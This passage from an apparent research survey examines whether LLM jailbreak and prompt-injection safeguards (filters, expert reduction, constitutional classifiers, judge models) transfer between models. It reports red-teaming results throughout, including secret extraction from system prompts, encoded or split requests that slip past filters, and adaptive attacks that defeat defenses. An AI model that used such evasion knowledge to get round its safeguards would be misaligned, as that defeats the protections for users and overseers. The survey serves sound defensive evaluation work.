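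| Model | All usual experts | About two thirds | Does the model rescale the remaining experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | No |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | No |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 41.7% | 42.6% | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | 5.9% | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 5.7% | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9% | 81.6% | Yes |

Rerunning the unmodified models changed each rate by at most 2.75 points. The changes on Ling-lite and GPT-OSS could therefore be chance, but the others are too large to be. Two human annotators confirmed the rise on Qwen1.5-MoE, which was 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers.

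The last column offers a partial explanation. Each expert's output has a weight. When an operator removes some experts, some models scale up the remaining weights to keep the same total. In the others, the experts' overall contribution shrinks. All five models that do not rescale complied more often at some setting, though two did so only after losing more experts. Of the four that do rescale, only Qwen3-30B got significantly worse under this jailbreak, and only with two of its eight experts.

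At that setting, the attack success rate on requests without a jailbreak rose from 1.27% to 31.57%. The figure is misleading because 67 of the 147 answers newly counted as harmful were mostly repeated text, and a second judge model measured a rise of only 1.48 percentage points. The model's accuracy had also collapsed. No operator would knowingly run a model in that state, so the moderate cuts in the table matter more in practice.

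On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 answers that turned harmful already differed from the original at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore run all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, then reduce the number of experts. This fix, SafeStart, kept the change under the same jailbreak to between −0.6 and +1.3 points on the three affected models. It did not work against every attack. With SafeStart on Ling-lite, a jailbreak that dictates the answer's opening words succeeded 12.5 points more often than on the original model, compared with 6.8 points when the operator reduced the experts throughout.

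A safeguard that depends on the first tokens of a model's output could also behave differently when reasoning mode is on, because those tokens then belong to the reasoning and the answer comes later. It would be prudent to test the model separately with reasoning on and off.

Making a model cheaper to run does not always weaken its refusals. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE compressed to 4 bits per parameter scored about 1.5 points lower on MMLU, but the first jailbreak's success rate also fell, by 8.5 percentage points. Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own test.

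### From open models to closed ones

Researchers need a model's parameters to train it, steer it or change its experts, so almost all of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. *SecAlign* includes one closed model, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI reportedly trained to give the user's instructions priority over text from tools. A simple attack succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0% on the five SecAlign models. But outsiders cannot run GPT-4o-mini without that training, so they cannot calculate its safeguard effect. The researchers also could not try their strongest attacks on it, because they could build those only on open models.

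Open models are more useful for finding how a safeguard can fail than for estimating how large its effect will be on a frontier model. The shortcut in SecAlign's training and the loss of refusals with fewer experts both have identifiable causes, and the developer of a closed model can look for the same faults in its own system. The points gained or lost on an 8-billion-parameter model are a poor estimate for a frontier model, which was trained differently and often starts with a different attack success rate.

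Customers of a closed model can't make these checks, and they may not know when the supplier changes how it serves the model. But they can regularly run a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests and compare the refusal rates. Potraghloo and colleagues' test of 1,416 prompts took minutes on a single graphics card. A similar test on a closed model could reveal a change in refusals, but the customer would have to ask the supplier what caused it.

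## Filters placed outside the model

A filter is separate from the model it protects, so a company that changes supplier can put its existing filter in front of the new model the same day. Some filters catch the same share of attacks, such as 90%, in front of any model, which suggests that filter results should transfer better than results for instructions or training. But the protection a filter adds can still differ between models, because a model may have refused some of those attacks anyway.

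### What each kind of filter reads

An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it. Given the same prompt and settings, it normally gives the same result whichever model is behind it. An output filter checks the answer, usually together with the prompt. Different models write different answers, so an output filter has different text to check for each model. Most filters of both kinds are themselves language models trained to label text as safe or harmful. Simpler filters apply a fixed rule without interpreting the text, such as blocking any answer that contains a certain password.

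Whether a filter works better on the input (the prompt) or the output (the model's answer) depends on the attack. In their survey of filters, Wang and colleagues tested a filter called WildGuard both ways on Vicuna-13B. One attack, which splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, succeeded 78% of the time without a filter, 33% with the input filter and 9% with the output filter. The input filter worked better against a tool that mutates jailbreak templates, which succeeded 82% of the time without a filter, 1% with the input filter and 41% with the output filter. The output filter raised fewer false alarms, flagging under 5% of a set of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with more than 10% for the input filter. But it has to wait for the model to finish its answer, which adds delay.

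### Why detection can transfer when protection does not

Suppose an input filter blocks 90 of 100 attacks and misses 10. Models A and B would each answer 20 of the 100 without the filter. A would answer 2 of the 10 that the filter misses, while B would answer all 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the filter blocks | 90 | 90 |
| Attacks that succeed without the filter | 20 | 20 |
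| Attacks that succeed with the filter | 2 | 10 |
| Safeguard effect | 18 points | 10 points |

The filter detects exactly as much on both models, and both models start from the same attack success rate. The effect still differs because the filter and model B have the same blind spot. In general:

remaining attack success rate = share of attacks the filter misses × share of the missed attacks that the model answers

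An input filter misses the same share of a fixed set of attacks whichever model it protects. The share of those missed attacks that succeed has to be measured on each model. Since only missed attacks can succeed, the filter's miss rate is an upper limit on the attack success rate that transfers between models. If a filter misses 10 of 100 attacks, no more than 10 can succeed on any model, as long as the attacks stay the same.

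### The same filters in front of two models

Wang and colleagues ran the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts, collected from the internet, against Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B:

| Input filter | Prompts missed | Attack success on Llama-3-8B | Attack success on Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama Guard | 56.3% | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| SelfDefend | about 28.5% | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

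Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, missed the same share of prompts on both models, but its effect was 1.6 points on Llama-3 and 28 points on Vicuna. Most of this gap comes from the models' different starting rates. With WildGuard, the choice of model hardly mattered, because few prompts got past the filter to either model.

WildGuard missed 79.7% of a set of 315 harmful requests in Bengali with both models. It lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna from 25.4% to 18.7%. On Llama-3 the rate was 4.4% with and without the filter, apparently because Llama-3 would not have answered any of the blocked requests harmfully.

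The ranking of the filters transferred between models much better than the size of their effects. Wang and colleagues compared 13 safeguards on Llama-3 and Vicuna, counting a filter twice if they tried it in both positions, and averaged the attack success rate over nine kinds of attack. Two of the 13, GradSafe and GradientCuff, examine calculations inside the protected model. The other 11 finished in almost the same order on both models, with only two neighboring pairs swapped. GuardReasoner, a filter that reasons before it decides, came first on both when it read the prompts, with average attack success rates of 13.5% on Llama-3 and 15.6% on Vicuna.

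Even detection did not transfer for GradSafe and GradientCuff, which did much worse with Vicuna than with Llama-3. On the 1,000 internet prompts, GradSafe missed 59.9% with Llama-3 and 99.4% with Vicuna, while GradientCuff missed 5.8% with Llama-3 and 35.1% with Vicuna. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to Vicuna's weaker safety training, because both methods rely on signs of that training inside the model.

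The ceiling on attack success also disappears when an attacker adapts. One automated attack in the survey revises its approach over several turns of conversation. Adding GuardReasoner to screen the prompts changed its success rate from 91% to 92% on Llama-3 and from 96% to 94% on Vicuna.

### Are jailbreaks of stronger models harder to filter?

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters with seven models in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, using ten jailbreak methods and 417 harmful requests. They concluded that at least one of the filters could detect nearly every attack. They also reported that two Llama models were harder to jailbreak than the others, but the jailbreaks that worked on them were stealthier and passed the filters more often. If so, a filter would add the least protection to the models that already refuse the most harmful requests.

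Their main results do not establish this, because the pass rates include attempts that the model refused. Here are the figures for Llama Guard against a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies:

| Model | Attack success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Attempts that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 75% | 6% | 24% |
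| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 67% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 77% | 61% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 82% | 79% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 9% |

More attempts passed on the Llama models, but an output filter should let refusals through because they are harmless. On Llama-3.1-8B, 27% of attempts passed although only 16% had succeeded, so at least 11% of all attempts were failed attacks that passed. The prompts were only somewhat harder to detect on the Llama models. Xin and colleagues give separate results for successful attacks on only one model, Mistral-7B.

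Wang and colleagues' data support the claim better. Of the 1,000 internet prompts, 78 succeeded on Llama-3 without a filter, and 62 of those (79%) still succeeded with Llama Guard in place. On Vicuna, 194 of 474 (41%) did. With SelfDefend and WildGuard, the share that still succeeded was more than twice as high on Llama-3 as on Vicuna, though the WildGuard comparison rests on counts of only 4 and 7 prompts. Both models received the same prompts, so none had been made stealthier for Llama-3. A more likely reason is that Llama-3 already refuses the blunt requests that filters catch easily, so the attacks that get past it are disproportionately ones that filters also miss.

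The finding that at least one filter catches nearly everything needs a similar correction. One of the six, Meta's Prompt Guard, flagged almost every jailbreak, but it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts that Xin and colleagues wrote on related topics. The same filter had a fairly low false-alarm rate in Wang and colleagues' tests. Xin and colleagues added its score for prompt injection to its score for jailbreaks, which may explain the difference. A company that copies a filter from a published test therefore needs to copy its settings too. Llama Guard was more useful in practice, catching 96% of the harmful requests in their plain form and flagging 6% of the harmless ones.

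### When the prompts change

An input filter's performance depends on the prompts people send, even though it may not depend on the protected model. Researchers at IBM tested this in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), which compares how well 15 safeguards tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. They trained four of the filters themselves, then tested them both on held-out prompts from the training collections and on prompts from other collections.

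| Filter trained by the researchers | Malicious prompts caught, familiar collections | Malicious prompts caught, new collections |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word counts only) | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% |

All four filters caught a smaller share of malicious prompts on the new collections. DeBERTa, a small language model by current standards, held up best, but its false alarms rose from about 0.4% of harmless prompts to about 2.9%. Because only about 1 in 28 prompts in the new collections was malicious, nearly half of the prompts DeBERTa flagged were harmless.

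Larger filters were not clearly better. Llama Guard 2 caught 49.7% of the malicious prompts in the new collections. IBM's own Granite Guardian caught 94.4%, but it flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either simple filters are good enough or the public collections are too narrow to show the advantage of complex filters. The new collections contained only 376 malicious prompts, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

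Filters built to catch harmful requests can be weaker still against prompt injections, which often ask for something that looks ordinary. Wang and colleagues tested several on 203 injections and found their detection modest at best, and guard models also did poorly against the injections in INFUSE. A company that moves from a chatbot to an agent therefore can't assume its filter will work as well as before, even if it keeps the same model.

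### Why one output filter stopped every leak

The best result for any filter comes from Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, into a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the responses to improve the next ten. Four written safeguards, tested separately, all gave way within 277 rounds, and an input filter gave way after 39. A fixed rule that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt let nothing through, and the study reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

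The task was unusually easy to filter because the developer knew the secrets in advance, there were only three, and each was a distinctive string that few harmless answers would contain. A developer can't make a similar list for harmful advice, because a model can word it in too many ways.

The scoring also made a perfect result almost certain. The filter and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact text from the system prompt. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the program would not have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss encoded and reworded secrets.

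This rule should work equally well against word-for-word leaks on any model. For disguised leaks, the model matters again, because some models may be more likely than others to encode a secret when asked. The study tested the safeguards only on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can't show whether this is true. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were tested against the attacker without any added safeguard, and both revealed all three secrets. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They advise keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which would protect the secrets on every model, with or without the filter.

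### Small models as an early warning

An output filter has more information than an input filter, but it can't run until the main model produces text. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes a compromise in which a very small model first writes 20 draft answers to the prompt and an ordinary filter judges each one. If the filter judges more than 15% of the drafts unsafe, which means at least four, the prompt is not sent to the main model. The drafts can be poor because users never see them.

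The method treats an attack's success on a small model as a warning, and it helped most against attacks that often transferred to the small models. Suffix attacks built on three larger models transferred at rates of up to 88%. With a 125-million-parameter draft model, the safeguard missed on average 57% fewer of these attacks than the same filter reading only the prompt. Readable jailbreaks written by another tool transferred less, mostly below 20%, and the improvement was only about 8%. The safeguard let through 98% of harmless prompts, as the ordinary filter did. It rejected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while an output filter sometimes had to wait minutes for the largest models to answer.

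Suffixes transferred better than readable jailbreaks, which is odd because Lin and colleagues found the reverse. The draft model may be the reason. OPT-125M, the model used for the 57% figure, has had no safety training, so it needs no jailbreak to continue a harmful request. A suffix leaves the original request visible, whereas a readable jailbreak may hide it in a story that such a small model can't follow. If so, the drafts reveal the underlying request more than whether the attack transfers. Testing the same harmful requests without a jailbreak would distinguish between the two explanations.

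The safeguard also missed 17% fewer attacks on average than an output filter on the main model's own answers, but the difference varied widely between attacks and models, and in some cases the safeguard did worse. A company using the safeguard would have to choose a draft model as well as a filter. Two of the small models, both from the SmolLM2 family, were much less sensitive to the suffix attacks than the others.

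### Do combinations keep their rank?

Many companies use several safeguards together, and there are too many possible combinations to test each one on every new model. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for good combinations among 15 safeguards. They measured protection on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are easy to break, and then tried three recommended combinations on two newer models with mostly new harmful requests. The figures are average relative reductions in the attack success rate:

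| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a written reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two input filters, chosen to save memory | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The order is the same in every column, although the top two are practically tied on Gemini. This was an easy test, because a combination with six safeguards should beat one with two on almost any model. Retesting combinations with similar scores would be more informative. For example, a set of three input filters scored 94.2% on the original models, almost the same as the second row, but Luo and Han did not test it on the newer ones.

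The ranking by usefulness did change. Luo and Han recommend the second combination for companies that care most about answer quality. On the models they used to choose it, it lowered a standard quality score by 7.8%, while the largest combination lowered it by 9.2%. On the newer models, the largest combination did better, raising the score by 1.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and lowering it by 0.5% on Gemini, while the recommended one lowered it by 1.9% and 2.5%. Luo and Han suggest that the written reminder led GPT-5.4-mini to give clearer answers. The differences are small, but a company that followed the recommendation on either newer model would have given up some protection without gaining any quality.

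Adding more filters also helped less than their separate results would suggest. Four output filters removed 67%, 71%, 16% and 67% of successful attacks when used alone. If they missed attacks independently, all four together would remove about 97%. They removed 87.6%, not much more than the 83.7% for the best pair. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over five kinds of attack, but the gap suggests that the filters often miss the same attacks. All four are language models trained for much the same task, so they may share weaknesses, as chatbots do.

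### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers describes two filters built specifically for its Claude models, one for prompts and one for answers. To train them, Anthropic has a language model generate examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The answer filter reads each answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, no participant found a single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden test questions. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

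A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation, because attackers had found ways to make harmful answers look innocent in isolation. A probe first checks Claude's internal activity, and only suspicious conversations go on to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

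In both cases the attackers targeted Claude, so the results do not show how much protection the filters would add to another company's model. The newer design is also harder to transfer because its probe is tied to one model's internal activations. Another developer would have to train a new probe and set its threshold again, whereas an external filter can at least read another model's prompts and answers. The constitution and the method of generating examples from it are easier to reuse because neither depends on Claude's internals.

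## How the measurement can create or hide a difference between models

Anyone who compares models has to decide what counts as a successful attack, how many attempts each model gets and which attacks to use. These choices can make two similar models look different or hide a real difference. A November 2026 study of seven open models shows both effects by scoring the same answers with two judges and publishing both sets of results.

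### The same answers, scored twice

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, each model received 250 prompts, 50 from each of five classes such as role-play and disguised requests. Two judges scored the answers. The first was a simple rule that counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. The second was a language model, Phi-4, which labeled each answer harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The first two labels counted as successful attacks.

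| Model | Rule-based judge | Judge that read the answers | Fully harmful answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked far more vulnerable than Llama-3-8B under the rule, but the two were practically equal under the second judge (p = 0.73). Most of the false gap came from punctuation. The rule's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote its refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 attacks that the rule counted as successful against Llama-3.1-8B had in fact met with such refusals. Excluding them leaves 53 successes (21.2%), compared with 42 for Llama-3-8B.

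The rule also hid a difference between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. It gave both models exactly the same rate, while the second judge found twice as many successes on Mistral as on Llama. Someone using the rule to choose a stand-in for Mistral would have thought Llama matched it exactly.

The second judge, Phi-4, also has problems. It saw only the first 500 characters of each answer, and nobody has validated it against human labels. It was also one of the seven models tested, so it judged its own answers. The researchers decided to count partly harmful answers after seeing the judge's results. If only fully harmful answers count, the harmful-answer rate is below 3% for every model except Mistral.

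### Did paraphrasing backfire on Mistral?

The study's small safeguard tests, with 20 prompts on each of two models, used the rule-based judge. In one test, the model rewrote the user's prompt to remove any manipulative framing and then answered the new version. This cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the rate rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B.

Successes on Mistral rose from 10 to 12. In the case most favorable to the claim, ten prompts succeeded both times and two succeeded only after paraphrasing. Even if paraphrasing had no effect, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. If we treat the two runs as independent, the increase is 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 31, so paraphrasing could have lowered Mistral's true success rate by 20 points.

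If the judge was right, the drop on Llama from nine successes to one is too large to be chance. However, about half of that model's successes in the main test were refusals that the judge misread. If four of the nine were also misread refusals, the real drop was from five to one, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18). The difference between the safeguard's effects on the two models would then shrink from 50 ± 39 points to 30 ± 37 points. The models also received different versions of the safeguard, because each did its own paraphrasing.

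Apparent transfer is just as uncertain. A safety reminder in the system prompt removed 40 points on both models, but with 20 prompts per condition, the true effects could differ by up to about 35 points in either direction. The study describes all its safeguard results as provisional. Many papers don't address this uncertainty. According to a review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of 445 papers on language model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

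### Judges that make different errors on different models

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors change the measured attack success rate:

measured rate = share of successes the judge catches × true rate + share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each, but its errors differ. On system A, it catches 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, for a measured rate of 46%. On system B, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, for a measured rate of 60%. These errors create a 14-point difference between two equally vulnerable systems.

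A safeguard effect can survive such errors better than a single rate can. If the judge makes the same errors with and without the safeguard, part of the formula cancels:

measured effect = (share caught − share wrongly flagged) × true effect

The bracket is 0.6 for both systems, so a safeguard that removes 30 points would appear to remove 18 on each. Both measured reductions are too low, but the comparison between the models is still correct. The comparison becomes inaccurate if the bracket differs between the models, or if the safeguard changes how a model words its answers. For example, a safety prompt that only led Llama-3.1-8B to write "cannot" instead of "can't" could have lowered its measured rate without preventing any harm.

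*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, one widely used judge correctly labeled about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. These figures are unusually low because people labeled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. Taking a vote among the judges would not have solved the problem, because when three were wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

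### Models that looked safer under attack

Many jailbreak tests report only the success rate under attack, which doesn't show how often the model would have answered the same requests anyway. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, therefore tested each request both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreaks. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers eight open models and 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. Its main measure is the resilience gap:

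resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%, so safe answers fell from 88.92% to 81.35%. This change measures the effect of the attacks on the models, not the effect of a safeguard.

The average hides a large difference between the smaller and larger models. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average near zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when given plain requests.

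The benchmark paper offers several explanations. These models may really be robust, or they may recognize the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. They may fail to understand a disguised request and so give a harmless answer. The judge may miss harmful content when the answer is disguised, and generation settings may also play a role. The results do not show which explanation is right, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy the protection. A model that refuses familiar jailbreak formats may fail against a new one, and if a model is protected because it cannot decode a request, a more capable successor may lack that protection.

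The choice of requests may also have contributed. The developers kept a request only if its plain version had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 systems in a screening run. The plain versions were therefore already known to work, unlike the rewritten ones. Each model's plain-request rate is also based on just 264 answers, so a rate of 11% is uncertain by almost 4 points either way, which is more than the 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B.

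Judge error is a larger concern. On a sample of 859 responses labeled by people, mostly by one person each, the automatic judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged 37.9% of the benchmark's answers even if all of them were safe. It flagged fewer than 19%, so the rates do not hold across the whole benchmark, and readers cannot use them to correct the results. The sample consisted of responses to jailbreaks, which the developers say are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If the judge's rate of wrongly flagging safe answers were about 8 percentage points higher for jailbreaks than for plain requests, that alone could produce the average gap.

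An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points. The developers warn against interpreting the drop to 7.57 points as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions.

### One attempt or many

A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, as the reruns in the Arena showed. A study that counts a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds will report a higher rate than one that makes a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request and another scored 31% with one attempt at each. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

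Even when two models are tested with the same number of attempts, that number can affect whether one looks more vulnerable. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time on both models. On model A, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, while on model B every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. After ten attempts per request, attackers will have succeeded at least once on 20% of the requests on A and about 89% on B. A test with one attempt per request would miss this difference. Researchers saw a similar effect on Llama 2 when they made its choice of words more random. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the rate of success on at least one of 49 attempts rose.

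More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated requests unchanged, a check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, but a judge that read the answers gave 50%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

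Some judges change their verdict on the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when ten verdicts in a row had to be "harmful" instead of one. They tested only ten prompts, but the cause was clear because the drop disappeared when they switched off the judge's randomness. With one of their two judges, the drop was larger for larger target models, so this randomness can also distort a comparison between models. Switching it off makes a judge's verdicts consistent, but they may still be wrong.

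### The choice of attacks

Many attacks have settings, and researchers often publish only the result for the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 settings of an attack that hides requests in a code:

| Model | Success at the best setting | Average over 36 settings | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
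| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the difference between Mistral and Llama is 64, 13 or 57 points depending on the measure. Someone who compared Mistral's average from one paper with Llama's best result from another would conclude that the two models were about equally vulnerable. The last column also reflects the 36 attempts made for each request.

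Differences between attacks can be larger still. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge. Success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for another. Attacks on GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 9%, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A test with three or four attacks could make either model look safe or unsafe, depending on which attacks were chosen. The strongest attack also varies by model. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

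Tuning attacks on particular models can also bias the result. MLCommons chose its attack settings based on how well they worked on three models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models it then tested, and MLCommons acknowledges that this may have inflated Qwen's gap.

A safeguard's measured performance depends on the test set. *PIArena* (2026) found that safeguards against prompt injection that worked on one set of tests often failed on others. If one company tests a safeguard on its own model with its own attacks, and another gets a worse result with a different model and different attacks, the worse result may come from the change in attacks rather than the change in model.

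### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks have often beaten safeguards that looked strong on fixed tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports breaking 12 such safeguards, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. If a fixed test shows attack success close to 0% on two models, the safeguard may therefore have transferred only its ability to stop the attacks in that test.

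In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) show that testing with a fixed attack can hide a difference between models. They tested ten safeguards against prompt injection on five models, first with a fixed attack and then with attacks that a program revised separately for each protected system. With a filter called PIGuard, the fixed attack never succeeded on any model, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

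The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no safeguard, so it could not show whether a safeguard helped. Results also depended on the user's task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document or web page said. Two companies with the same model and filter could therefore get very different protection if their users give the agent different kinds of tasks.

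The result of an adaptive test depends on how hard the attacker tries. If researchers spend a week attacking the source model and then replay those attacks on the target, only the source has faced an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* used different attacks and test sets for different safeguards, and warns that its figures are not necessarily comparable across them. If attackers succeed more than 90% of the time on both models, the success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points, even though one model may have taken far more effort to break.

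### A minimum design for testing safeguard transfer

A credible test needs at least the following:

1. Decide in advance whether to test for any benefit on the target model, a similar benefit or the same best option. A test for a similar benefit needs a scale and a largest difference that would still count as similar. A test for the best option needs at least two safeguards.

2. Run both models with and without the safeguard, using the same requests, agent software and judge. Attacks must succeed often enough without the safeguard to leave it something to prevent. Report the results separately for each class of attack.

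3. Use enough attacks. Suppose a safeguard lowers the rate from 50% to 20% on one model and from 50% to 35% on the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 15-point difference in effect, researchers need about 310 independent attacks in each of the four conditions. With 20, the difference would have to be almost 60 points. Near-copies of the same attack count for less, so the real number may need to be higher.

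4. Make the same number of attempts at each request in every condition, and report both the average success per attempt and the share of requests broken at least once.

5. Give attackers the same time and budget to adapt to each of the four systems. Report these results separately from those for fixed attacks.

6. Have people label a random sample of answers from each condition without knowing which condition it came from. The sample must include answers that the judge called safe, or it will not reveal missed attacks. Even 100 answers per condition would probably have exposed the apostrophe fault, which affected about a fifth of Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

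7. Run harmless requests with and without the safeguard, to detect excessive refusals.

8. Check that the safeguard reached the model and that the scoring program could read the answers. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, found that on two benchmarks none of their formatting changes had reached the prompts that were actually scored, although a check elsewhere in the program suggested that nearly all had. In another test, their program could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. In a safeguard test, either fault could look like a failure to transfer.

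9. Publish the uncertainty of the difference between the two effects, not just of each success rate. It is not enough that the effect is statistically significant on one model and not on the other, since the two effects may still be almost the same size.

Two models are enough to test whether a safeguard transfers from one to the other. Testing whether it transfers between models in general requires many more, from several developers, because each model adds only one case.

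## Predicting a safeguard's effect on a model not yet tested

Companies can rarely run hundreds of attacks in every condition on each model they consider, so it would help to predict a safeguard's effect from results on other models. Helm, Liu and Yang tried this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, with far more models than the other safeguard studies described so far. They collected answers from 82 models from 24 providers, and had complete data for 79 of the models. They also tested 100 versions of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model that differed only in their system prompts.

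### Turning answers into distances

The method assumes that models which answer alike will also react alike to a safeguard. Each model received 2,622 prompts: 2,368 harmful requests in 11 categories and 254 harmless ones that resemble them. An embedding model then converted every answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings. The distance between two models combines the distances between their answers to each prompt:

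distance between two models = √(average over all prompts of the squared distance between their answers)

Suppose two models' answers to four prompts differ by 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The squares of these differences are 0, 0, 0.36 and 0.64, which average 0.25. The distance between the models is the square root of that average, 0.5.

A program then places the models on a map with a few dimensions, matching the calculated distances as closely as possible. Unlike the comparison of internal representations described earlier, this method needs only the models' answers, so it works on closed models.

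Models close together on the map tended to have similar attack success rates. Maps built from the harmless prompts predicted these rates about as well as maps built from a typical category of harmful prompts. A company might therefore be able to place a new model on the map without sending it any harmful prompts.

### Borrowing a safeguard from the nearest model

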